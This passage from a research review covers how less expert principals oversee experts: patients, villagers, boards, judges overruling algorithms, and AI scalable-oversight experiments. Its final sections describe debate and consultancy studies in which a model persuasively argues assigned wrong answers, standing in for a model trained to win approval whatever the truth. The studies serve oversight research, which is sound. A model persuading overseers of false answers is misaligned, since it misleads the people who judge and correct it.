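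Physicians also had better results. Outside the HMO hospitals, their rates of serious tears and infections were each 1.2 percentage points lower, and their babies had slightly fewer injuries. If obstetricians had merely been letting their colleagues take greater risks, some of these results should have been worse.

The Texas records also listed the specialties of many of the physician mothers. Those whose work was relevant to childbirth or surgery had a cesarean rate about 4 percentage points lower than other mothers, compared with only about 1 point lower for those in less relevant fields. This suggests that medical knowledge mattered more than a doctor's status. Still, Johnson and Rehavi can't entirely rule out that obstetricians took more care with their colleagues.

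The patient may not have to say anything to get this benefit. In Johnson and Rehavi's model, an obstetrician earns an extra amount $\pi$ from surgery, but doesn't know whether the patient can tell that she doesn't need it. An informed patient would refuse an unnecessary operation and think less of the doctor for suggesting it. If the doctor thinks the chance that the patient is informed is $p$, then in the simplest version he will recommend surgery to patients who fall short of the proper medical threshold by as much as

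$$\frac{\pi(1-p)}{2p}.$$

Raising $p$ from 10 to 25 percent cuts this margin by two-thirds, and raising it to 50 percent cuts the margin to a ninth of its original size. The doctor can't tell exactly who is informed, so an uninformed patient is also protected if she looks as though she might be informed. This may be why a single question had an effect in China. But this protection depends on the doctor's incentives, so he is tempted again when he meets a patient who is clearly uninformed.

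### Why knowing more often changes little

Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, made a similar comparison across many kinds of care. They used ten years of data from the American Military Health System, according to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal. They checked how often doctors who were patients, and comparable patients who were not doctors, received care that guidelines recommend and avoided low-value care. The doctors did slightly better, "but not by much and not always".

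The two studies' findings are closer than they seem. Even in the childbirth study, full medical training prevented only about one cesarean in fourteen. But there are several reasons to expect a larger effect in childbirth.

One difference is money. The obstetricians in Johnson and Rehavi's study had a financial reason to recommend one kind of birth, and an informed patient could resist that recommendation. Military doctors are usually on a salary, so their advice may be less biased to begin with. A salary doesn't remove every incentive, though, as the HMO hospitals show.

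A patient's medical knowledge may also matter less when a guideline already says what to do, as it did for the care Frakes and colleagues studied. Most doctors presumably know such guidelines, so a patient who also knows them may have little to add. Consistent with this, the difference in childbirth appeared only in decisions made during labor, where guidelines are often vague.

Doctors also aren't experts in everything. A psychiatrist with a heart problem may know little more about the latest treatments than other educated patients. Most doctors in a broad comparison will receive most of their care outside their own specialty, and Johnson and Rehavi found only a small effect for such doctors.

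Frakes and colleagues, quoted in The Hospitalist, suggest another explanation, that patients may remain "generally deferential" to their doctors even when they are almost fully informed. If so, teaching patients more medicine will achieve little unless they are also willing to disagree with their doctors. Neither study measured what patients said to their doctors, so it is hard to tell how much deference contributes.

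Both comparisons give a rough upper limit on what educating patients could achieve, because no information campaign will teach them as much as medical school does. The limit doesn't apply to other ways patients can contribute, such as explaining which risks they are willing to take.

### Villagers and their clinics

One patient's complaint may be easy to ignore, so aid organizations have encouraged whole communities to monitor the services they use. The World Bank invested an estimated $85 billion in programs of this kind in the early 2000s.

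Much of the enthusiasm for community monitoring in health care came from a Ugandan experiment that the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson began in 2004. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials, describes this and related work, which covered 75 rural dispensaries, in *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*. Facilitators gave villagers a report card on their local clinic and helped them draw up a plan for improving it. Villagers then met the clinic's staff to agree on what each side would do. Björkman and Svensson found that villagers put more pressure on the clinics, care improved and more people used it. They also found that infants weighed more and fewer children under five died.

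A decade later, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, tested a program that followed the original as closely as possible. Across 187 clinics, they compared those randomly assigned to receive the full program with those that received none of it, and they followed 7,288 households. The clinics had plenty of room to improve, since only 29 percent of staff were present when researchers arrived unannounced at the start of the study.

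On average, 100 people came to each community meeting. The report cards compared the clinic with others in its district, and local artists drew pictures for people who couldn't read. Facilitators returned every six months to check on progress.

Twenty months after the program began, the quality of care had improved by 0.07 standard deviations and patient satisfaction by 0.08. A change of 0.07 would move a typical household's experience from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs, and staff were slightly more likely to explain a diagnosis clearly. But the program had no detectable effect on how many people used the clinics, children's health or child deaths. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects on these outcomes.

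Villagers didn't monitor the staff more closely either, so something else must have caused the small improvement in care. Raffler and colleagues think the staff responded directly to the program, since they had also seen the report cards and made their own plans. The heart surgeons in Pennsylvania responded to their report cards in much the same way.

The improvement was about as large after 20 months as after eight. But facilitators were still visiting, so the trial can't show whether the staff would have kept it up on their own.

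Raffler and colleagues give two main reasons why the villagers did so little. First, villagers could learn from a report card that their clinic was doing badly but not whose fault it was, which was also the difficulty Holmström's employer had. Staff could blame the government for late deliveries or a lack of money, and they were often right. Second, villagers had no practical way to punish a bad health worker. Local officials did, and where they attended the meetings, the effect on quality was nearly twice as large. However, the researchers didn't assign officials to meetings at random, and the clinics that attracted them may have differed in other ways.

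The first trial's success is harder to explain. Raffler and colleagues point to the improvement in Ugandans' health between that trial and their own. In 2004, 117 in every 1,000 children died before age five, compared with 59 in 2014. They compared six trials of similar programs in five countries and found that clinic use rose in the three places with the highest child mortality, but not in the other three. In their own trial, child deaths did fall in the areas where they had been most common.

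If this explanation is right, such programs save lives mainly by getting sick people to visit a clinic, which doesn't require the staff to improve. But six trials are too few to establish a pattern, and the places differed in many other ways. The first trial was also much smaller, so chance may have exaggerated its effects. Of the trials that measured pressure from citizens, only the first found that it increased.

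### Auditors and villagers on Indonesian roads

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken directly compares villagers with professional auditors. His experiment covered more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where officials could steal by overstating what they had spent. Olken measured the theft by comparing the amount each village reported with independent engineers' estimates of what the finished road should have cost.

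The government normally audited 4 percent of such projects. In some villages, Olken had the audit rate raised to 100 percent, which reduced the share of spending that went missing by eight percentage points. In others, he encouraged ordinary villagers to help monitor the project, for example by inviting them to meetings where officials had to account for the money. This had little effect on average.

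Olken found that participation reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of spending. If a quarter of each budget had been disappearing, ending all wage theft would have cut total losses by only about six percentage points, less than the audits did.

Olken suggests that the villagers had a free-rider problem. Someone who complains about missing gravel takes all the risk of angering officials, but everyone who uses the road benefits. A worker who complains about his own missing wages gets the money himself. The expertise gap could also explain the result, because a worker knows whether he was paid, but it may take an engineer to tell whether a road contains all the gravel on the invoice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since wages were both easier to check and more worth complaining about.

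The same two conditions help explain the other results. The simulated patient in China could recognize an unnecessary prescription and had her own treatment at stake. A bypass patient in England could choose another hospital without persuading anyone else to act. A Ugandan villager who confronted a nurse had only averages as evidence and would have shared any benefit with the whole village.

Auditors don't need to care about the road, because checking it is their job, and they have the training to do it and the authority to get a response. But bringing them in may discourage villagers from monitoring the work themselves. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2020), Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalyzed Olken's experiment and found that participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no such effect in villages with one. They argue that people stop watching when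 they think a more effective monitor is doing it for them. If so, Olken's average understates what villagers can do when nobody else is checking, and a principal who hires an expert to check the work may lose some of the free help she already had.

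## Studies of boards, chief executives and managers over specialists

A chief executive has more power over an expert than a patient or a villager does, since she can assign the work, promote people and ask questions every day. But she often can't do the work herself. In 2009, doctors led only 235 of about 6,500 American hospitals. If organizations do better under leaders who know the work, a less expert principal probably lacks something that authority can't replace.

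### Hospitals led by doctors

*Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) presented the first statistical evidence on whether hospitals do better under doctors. Goodall used U.S. News & World Report's 2009 quality scores to list the top 100 American hospitals in each of three fields (cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease), then checked which of their chief executives had trained as doctors. Doctors led 51 of the cancer hospitals, 34 of the digestive ones and 37 of the heart ones.

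On the cancer list, doctor-led hospitals scored an average of 31.6 out of 100, and manager-led ones scored 23.6. Across the three fields, having a doctor in charge was associated with scores 8 to 9 points higher. In *A Theory of Expert Leadership* (2012), Goodall puts the advantage at approximately 25 percent above the average hospital. That figure is rough, since doctor-led cancer hospitals scored 34 percent higher than manager-led ones but 13 percent higher than the average for all 100 hospitals on the list.

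Scores varied far more among the doctor-led cancer hospitals than among the others, so a few famous institutions may have raised the average. But the pattern held when Goodall used ranks instead of scores, and when she excluded hospitals that appeared in more than one of the three lists.

Goodall warns that a comparison at a single point in time can't show that doctors are better leaders. The best hospitals may look for doctors to lead them, and doctors may prefer to lead the best hospitals. She thinks the result is still informative, because the best hospitals have the widest choice of candidates and tend to choose doctors. However, they may choose doctors for reasons other than better care. Part of each hospital's score is its reputation among physicians, which a distinguished doctor in charge might raise without improving treatment.

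The study also provides little evidence about how wide an expertise gap a hospital can tolerate, because it counted anyone with a medical degree as a doctor. A psychiatrist who runs a cancer center would count, despite knowing much less about tumors than the oncologists there.

### Players, drivers and supervisors

Basketball allows a better test, because a coach's record as a player was settled long before the games he coaches. In *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2008) used data from 15,000 professional games and found that a coach's success depended strongly on how good a player he had been about 20 years earlier. The effect was visible within 12 months of his hiring. In Science 2.0's *In basketball coaching experts make the best leaders*, Kahn says that having a former all-star as coach is worth about six places in the league table, although some former all-stars had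 losing records.

A team's wins can't have caused its coach's success as a player two decades earlier. But clubs choose their coaches, and a club that was about to improve for other reasons may have found it easier to hire a former star player.

A retired player who coaches a team oversees people who now outperform him. He can presumably still recognize a bad decision that he is too slow to avoid. The ability to recognize bad decisions is what a judge needs in the learning-theory models.

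Goodall describes similar findings in other fields. Universities did better some years after appointing presidents who were stronger scholars. In almost six decades of Formula 1 racing, the most successful team leaders were more likely to have started as drivers than as managers, mechanics or engineers. She concludes that leaders should be experts in their organization's "core business", but that term is ambiguous in racing. A Formula 1 team has to design and build a car as well as drive it, so if former engineers had won more often, that would also have seemed to support the theory.

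Expert leaders might help in several ways. Goodall and Stoller (2017), in *The future of clinical leadership*, describe a study of university departments in which staff were more satisfied under heads who were distinguished researchers. The study linked such heads to better feedback, more consultation and more autonomy. It also found that these heads made the department more attractive to outsiders. That would improve the department's work through selection, even if nobody already there got better.

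Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being*, come closer to measuring the expertise gap itself. About 1,600 British workers reported whether their supervisor could do the worker's job in the worker's absence, and the study also used American surveys with different questions about bosses. A boss's technical competence was the strongest single predictor of job satisfaction. Among workers who stayed in the same job, satisfaction tended to rise when their supervisor's competence rose.

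However, the British workers rated their own supervisors, and people who enjoy their jobs may think better of their bosses. A more factual measure, whether the supervisor had risen through the ranks or had started or owned the company, gave a smaller result. Among about 6,000 young Americans, those with such supervisors were more satisfied by 0.047 points on a four-point scale, about 7 percent of a standard deviation. Satisfied workers also don't necessarily do better work.

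### What general managers do better

English hospital boards with a larger share of doctors did not have more satisfied staff, which suggests that expertise in the work is not enough. The finding comes from *Does (professional) leadership matter for staff satisfaction?* (Veronesi, Jacobsen and Altanlar, 2025), which followed 148 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, for eight years. The average board had 11 or 12 members, one or two of them doctors.

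More doctors did help on boards whose doctors had spent at least about ten years in management roles, and on boards whose members had served together for more than about 1.6 years on average. On such boards, one more doctor would move a trust in the middle of the satisfaction ranking up by about five percentile points. The average trust met neither threshold, since its doctors had eight years of management experience and its board members had served together for less than a year and a half.

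In their review of earlier research, Veronesi and colleagues report that hospitals with doctors in charge tend to have better care and lower death rates, while those run by general managers tend to have better operational and financial results. They describe the evidence as contradictory and often methodologically weak. A specialist might do worse because she steers money toward her own profession's concerns or finds it hard to explain herself to people in other fields.

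A hospital employs surgeons, pharmacists, nurses and accountants, and no chief executive can match the expertise of all of them. Appointing a doctor as chief executive narrows the gap with some staff but not with others. Most leaders therefore need to know how to help people whose work they don't fully understand.

### Do good managers improve people or move them?

In *The Value of Bosses*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2012) measured how much bosses affected workers' output at a large service company. A computer recorded how fast each of 23,878 workers dealt with customers' transactions. Workers changed bosses three or four times a year, so the researchers could compare each worker's output under different bosses.

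Replacing a boss from the bottom 10% with one from the top 10% raised a team's output about as much as adding one worker to a team of nine. Each worker handled about 1.3 more transactions an hour, on top of about ten. A year after a worker left a boss, only about a quarter of that boss's effect remained, or about a third of a transaction an hour.

The bosses in this company mostly taught and motivated people and rarely decided who did which task. Lazear and colleagues had no evidence on whether the part of a boss's effect that lasted came from teaching and the part that faded came from motivation. They also point out that if every boss taught the same lasting skills equally well, comparing bosses would not reveal that teaching. They didn't measure how good each boss was at the workers' job, so the study can't show whether the best bosses were the most expert.

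A manager who can move people between jobs may have a more lasting effect. In *Making the Invisible Hand Visible*, Minni (2025) studied ten years of records on about 200,000 office workers and 30,000 managers at a consumer goods multinational. She classified managers as good if they were first promoted to management unusually young, and called this group, about a quarter of all managers, "high-flyers".

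The company regularly rotated managers between teams, and workers had no say in whom they got. Minni compared teams that went from an ordinary manager to a high-flyer with teams that went from one ordinary manager to another. Both groups changed managers, so any difference between them should come from the kind of manager who arrived.

Seven years later, workers who had gained a high-flyer had made 40 percent more sideways moves to other jobs in the company, and they earned 13 percent more. Better pay could simply reflect a generous boss, but among sales staff, performance against targets was also higher after three years, by about a third of a standard deviation. (In a 2024 draft of the paper, Minni had put the pay difference at 30 percent, so its exact size is uncertain.)

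Minni estimates that the sideways moves account for 64 percent of the effect on salary increases. If the same share applies to pay, about 8 of the 13 percentage points came from finding people more suitable jobs, and 5 came from everything else, including any teaching. She thinks 64 percent is probably too low, because it leaves out promotions and people whose manager rightly kept them where they were. But it could also be too high if the workers who moved were already about to do well. Minni advises caution because the calculation depends on strong assumptions about why some people moved and others didn't.

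Minni's other evidence also favors matching. Workers who later lost a high-flyer did no worse than those who got a second one. If high-flyers had helped mainly by watching workers or urging them on, the benefit should have faded when the high-flyer left. This doesn't rule out teaching, since workers keep what they learn. But Minni argues that people who get better at a job have more reason to stay in it, and these workers moved, often to jobs with quite different tasks.

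One worker told her about a manager who noticed the worker's interest in graphic design during a routine presentation and later arranged for the worker to lead the design of a campaign. The manager needed to notice the interest and know that the campaign was coming, but didn't need to be a better designer than the worker. High-flyers spent 19 percent more time than other managers in one-on-one meetings with their staff, which would have given them more chances to notice such interests.

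Minni doesn't report whether high-flyers could do their subordinates' jobs. People promoted young have usually had less time to master the work, so greater technical skill is unlikely to be their main advantage, although they may be more able. Her result is therefore some of the best evidence that a manager can make a lasting improvement in experts' work without being the better expert. However, the workers' jobs may have changed more than the workers themselves did.

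### What directors do with their authority

Directors see far less of a company than its managers do. An outside director, who doesn't work for the company, may attend only a few meetings a year. A board of outside directors may therefore have what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to decide, without much real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach read the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. They report that managers presented only one option on 99 percent of the issues discussed, and that the boards disagreed with the chief executive 2.5 percent of the time.

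These boards asked for more information on 8 percent of issues and took an initiative of their own on about the same share. Since a meeting covers many issues, the boards did at least one of these things, or voted against the chief executive, in 63 percent of meetings. The low rate of disagreement is hard to interpret, because the directors may have been approving whatever they saw, or the managers may have dropped any plan they expected the directors to question.

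Whether outside directors help seems to depend on how easily they can learn about the company. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, studies the effect of new American rules that forced some companies to add outsiders to their boards in the early 2000s. Because the rules imposed the new directors, the companies weren't just adding outsiders when they expected to do well. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily understand, such as those that many financial analysts followed, and got worse at companies where information was hard to obtain.

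The initial gap in knowledge may therefore matter less than how hard it is to narrow. A director who knows nothing about a supermarket chain can read its accounts and compare it with other chains. At a company whose value depends on unfinished research, she may have to rely on what the researchers tell her.

Hospital boards can fail at the more basic step of finding out how their hospital compares with others. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the chairs of American nonprofit hospital boards for *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010). Fewer than half the chairs named quality of care as one of their board's top two priorities. Among hospitals with poor results, no chair thought their hospital was doing worse than a typical one.

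Boards of the better hospitals were more likely to discuss quality regularly, look at figures on it and have some training in it. A layperson can do all of these things. But the survey shares the weakness of Goodall's hospital study, because a hospital with good results may be more willing to show them to its board.

### Oversight that gets in the way

Closer supervision can make experts' work worse. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger combined engineers' assessments of how much the civil service had completed of about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria with a survey of how the responsible government organizations managed their staff. Completion rates were 18 percent higher where officials had one standard deviation more autonomy, and 14 percent lower where organizations' use of monitoring and incentives was one standard deviation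 higher.

These are correlations, and an organization that keeps failing to finish its projects may attract more monitoring. But there are good reasons to expect some harm from monitoring. Officials who have to account for every step may avoid sensible changes of plan, and they may put their effort into whatever the supervisor measures, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence of causation. It describes an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, with 600 officials who bought routine supplies for government offices and normally needed approval from government accountants. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group more authority over their purchases and offered some officials bonuses for good performance.

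Officials with more authority paid 9 percent less for goods of the same quality. The savings were greatest where the accountant tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall and worked only where the accountant did not cause such delays, because an incentive to buy well does little when officials can't get purchases approved.

This seems to conflict with Olken's finding that audits reduced theft from Indonesian road projects. One difference is that the Punjab accountants could stop a purchase before it happened, whereas Olken's auditors checked the work without having to approve each step. The accountants' checks therefore burdened honest officials as well as dishonest ones. Olken also added audits where they were rare, while the officials in Punjab already faced a check on everything they bought.

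### Civilians who questioned their generals

War leaders have often had to oversee experts without waiting for results, because a failed plan may lose the war. In *Supreme Command* (2002), the historian Eliot Cohen argues that Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion succeeded partly because they persistently questioned their generals about military details, rather than setting the war's aims and leaving the fighting to soldiers, as some think politicians should. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides spoke frankly but the civilian had the final say.

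In 1941, British commanders held an exercise that assumed Germany had landed five divisions on the Norfolk coast against heavy opposition. Churchill asked how the planners thought the Germans had managed it, including how many ships they had used. He then suggested that the same officers work out how Britain could land a similar force in France. He could test their assumption without knowing more about landings than they did, because if they believed Germany could do it so easily, they should have been able to explain why Britain couldn't.

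Asking a question like this is much easier for the principal than proposing a better plan, because it makes the experts check their own assumptions. Churchill was in much the same position as the judge in the ledger debate.

Cohen chose leaders who won. To estimate whether questioning helps, a historian would also have to count the leaders who questioned their generals closely and lost. Adolf Hitler, for example, interrogated his generals about details and overruled them, and Germany lost enormous numbers of soldiers because he refused to let armies retreat. Cohen does discuss failures, including the American war in Vietnam, where he thinks civilian leaders questioned the military too little.

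Cohen's four leaders also knew more about war than most civilians. Churchill had been an army officer and had twice served as the navy's civilian head, and Ben-Gurion spent months in 1947 studying the Jewish forces in Palestine before war broke out. The four knew less about fighting than their commanders, but they had learned enough to tell when an answer was evasive.

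## Experiments with people judging or overruling more accurate machines

Researchers can compare a machine's record when it works alone with its record when a person can overrule it. They can't come nearly as close to seeing how Churchill's generals would have done without his questions, because nobody can rerun the war.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. The median worker left after 99 days, often including several weeks of paid training, so the companies needed people who would stay longer. The companies introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the ratings but could ignore them.

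New workers stayed about 25 percent longer once managers had the test. Yet managers often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red one ahead of both. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants, and found that for every standard deviation by which a manager overruled the test more often, her workers stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. If managers had overruled the test because they noticed something in the interview that it missed, their workers should have stayed longer.

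The researchers had no data on job offers, so they couldn't tell a manager who had overruled the test from one whose green applicants had all turned her down. As a further check, they compared red applicants who were hired first with green or yellow applicants whom the same manager hired from the same pool in a later month. The greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12 percent longer. Greens who had been passed over for yellows stayed only 4 percent longer than the yellows, which could be chance. At the six companies with data on output per hour, there was no sign that overrides brought in faster workers, whose speed might have made up for their shorter stays.

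These managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs, where the work is harder to assess with a test.

### Judges who overruled a risk score

Bail judges in the United States decide whom to release before trial. In one large mid-Atlantic city, an algorithm gives them a recommendation and a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether judges made these decisions more accurate by overriding the algorithm.

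A strict judge will see little misconduct because she releases few people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, for example, they compared her results with what would have happened if she had released the 70 with the lowest scores. She had kept some of those 70 in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges nearly at random, which let the researchers estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

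Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also used the information in the case file in much the same way, but they seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey about setting money bail, they put more weight than the less accurate judges on a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, and less on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to jail a low-risk defendant after hearing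 that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The evidence on why the judges differed is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that private information helps only people who can tell which of it matters.

### Why it is hard to overrule an accurate machine

Suppose a machine answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A person checks its answers and overrules half of its ten mistakes and a tenth of its 90 right answers. She corrects five answers and spoils nine, so accuracy falls from 90 to 86 percent, even though she is five times as likely to overrule a mistake as a right answer.

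More generally, let the machine be right with probability $a$, and let the person overrule a share $h$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones. Together they are right with probability

$$a(1-f)+(1-a)h,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{h}{f}>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If a machine is right 73 percent of the time, a principal who overrules it improves the results only if she is more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a mistake as a right answer. That threshold rises to nine times at 90 percent accuracy and 99 times at 99 percent. A principal whose judgment stays the same will therefore go from helping to doing harm as the machine improves.

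Training a machine demands less of a person than overruling it does. In the learning models, a checker improves the agent as long as she rejects wrong answers more often than right ones and her mistakes have no pattern. The person in the example easily meets both conditions, so she might improve the machine by training it even if she might do harm by overruling it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the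 AI.

Within these averages, the effect of combining people with AI depended on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent when they could see the AI's answer, still less often than the AI. When identifying birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

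Showing people the AI's explanation or its level of confidence made no detectable difference on average, although researchers have worked extensively on both. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of what would happen in any particular hospital or office. The losses also came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the person and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but this could be chance.

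### Results with newer models

Most of those experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with more than 420 people from an online panel. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The model answered 68.9 percent correctly, and the majority answer of a few people was correct on 49.9 percent. People did better than the model on only one of the eight sets of questions, by one question out of 60.

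The researchers then had a program choose between the two answers according to how confident the model and the people were. This raised accuracy by 0.4 points, to 69.3 percent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so a program that always chose the better answer would have reached about 78 percent. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so the program couldn't identify which questions to leave to people.

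Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions the model was least sure about by showing them its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7. But most of the gain came from people accepting the model's answer when it was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, so the help may not have made them better at correcting the model.

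Doctors have had similar results. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomized trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems. Some used a system in which the clinician and an AI each gave an opinion, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. These clinicians were right 82 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for those with ordinary reference tools. The AI alone scored 90 percent, but the trial was too small to show that it was really better than the clinicians who used it. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), doctors scored 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

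The newer arrangement therefore seems to help doctors more, but neither trial provides evidence that the doctors helped the AI. Test cases also remove an advantage that doctors have in a clinic, where they can see how a patient walks and notice what she avoids talking about. In a test case, the model presumably reads the same description of the patient as the doctor does.

### When a less accurate person still adds something

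A person who is less accurate than a machine can still improve its answer if she has information the machine lacks. Suppose a risk score that is usually more accurate than the judge gives a defendant a 20 percent chance of missing court, or odds of 1 to 4. At the hearing, the judge learns that the defendant's sister will drive him to court. If people who miss court are half as likely to have such an arrangement as people who turn up, the odds fall to 1 to 8, or an 11 percent chance.

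If the algorithm's inputs already included the sister, however, the judge would be counting her twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyzes this mistake, called correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's evidence as separate from her own when the two overlap. The amount of overlap and how well she allows for it determine whether the best decision comes from the person, the AI or the person with the AI's help. Overlap also made the agreement between Goldman's two experts weaker evidence.

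People can also help because their mistakes differ from the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarizes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which found that groups combining doctors with AI models did better than doctors or AI systems alone because their errors partly canceled out. Such a group can outvote a doctor who is wrong, whereas a doctor who can overrule the AI can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

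Having people decide before they see the AI's answer also seems to help. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises and a person decides, with one where the two judge each case independently and a person approves the final choice. Across more than 50,000 human choices, independent judgment did better than advice, even advice with explanations. The exception was where people were no more accurate than a coin flip, and so had no useful judgment for the AI's advice to override.

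### Using non-experts to supervise and experts to score

People can question a language model, ask it for evidence or have a second model look for faults, whereas a manager with a hiring test can only accept or ignore its rating. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test whether such methods let people supervise a model that outperforms them. For example, people without medical training might try to get good medical advice from a model, and doctors would then grade the advice. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of its non-expert supervisors and that of the experts. The experts provide the ground truth but take no part in the supervision.

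*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test. Participants answered exam questions from many subjects, and questions about long passages that they didn't have time to read properly. They could chat with a language model that was often wrong. They did substantially better than they had unaided, and also better than the model alone.

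The simplest method available produced this encouraging result. But the model was weak by today's standards, and people can catch more mistakes when a model makes more of them. The design also needs experts who are better than the model, or at least questions with known answers, and such experts are harder to find now that models are stronger.

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study improved their own answers, but the model did not change. Nearly all experiments with human judges likewise measure only whether the principal judges better. Better judgment is necessary for improving the agent, but it doesn't show that the principal can do so.

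### An adviser who may be lying

Researchers usually test debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers, by comparing it with consultancy. In consultancy, a single model tries to persuade the judge of one answer, and the judge can ask it questions. The experimenters assign the answer, which is wrong half the time, and the model argues just as hard either way.

Consultancy is a harsh test of a lone adviser, because the adviser gives bad advice half the time, far more often than most surgeons would. It is meant to represent a model that has learned to win approval whether or not it is right. If debate beats consultancy, a judge who can't trust her adviser is better off also hearing an opponent. She might still do better with no advice, so a good experiment also measures how well judges do alone.

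According to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, two studies by Parrish and colleagues in 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023 Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and people judged more accurately after debate than after consultancy. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive.

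Hiding a text from the judge creates an unusual gap between her and the debaters, because she could close it by reading the text. A debater who quotes the right passage gives her nearly everything she was missing. A patient who is shown her scan, by contrast, still can't interpret it. When Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judges in a 2024 study, using AI models as judges, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer without a debate. Elasky and colleagues concluded in 2026 that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

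People with strong opinions can still learn from a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 and asked them whether claims about it were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after consultancy.

### An experiment with 507 judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published one of the most thorough tests with human judges. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and the printing of human organs, and wrote ten pairs of claims about each. One pair consisted of the true claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the false claim that it funded research into such flights and then decided they were not viable.

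Each participant chose the claim that seemed right and said how confident they were. Participants in the main debate group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. Each copy had three short turns. Nobody was allowed to look anything up.

In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Of its 92 people, 19 switched from the wrong claim to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. More people switched there, 34 out of 80, but 18 went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 points out of 100, a larger increase than after debate, so a principal who relied on a single persuasive adviser would have become much more confident without becoming more accurate.

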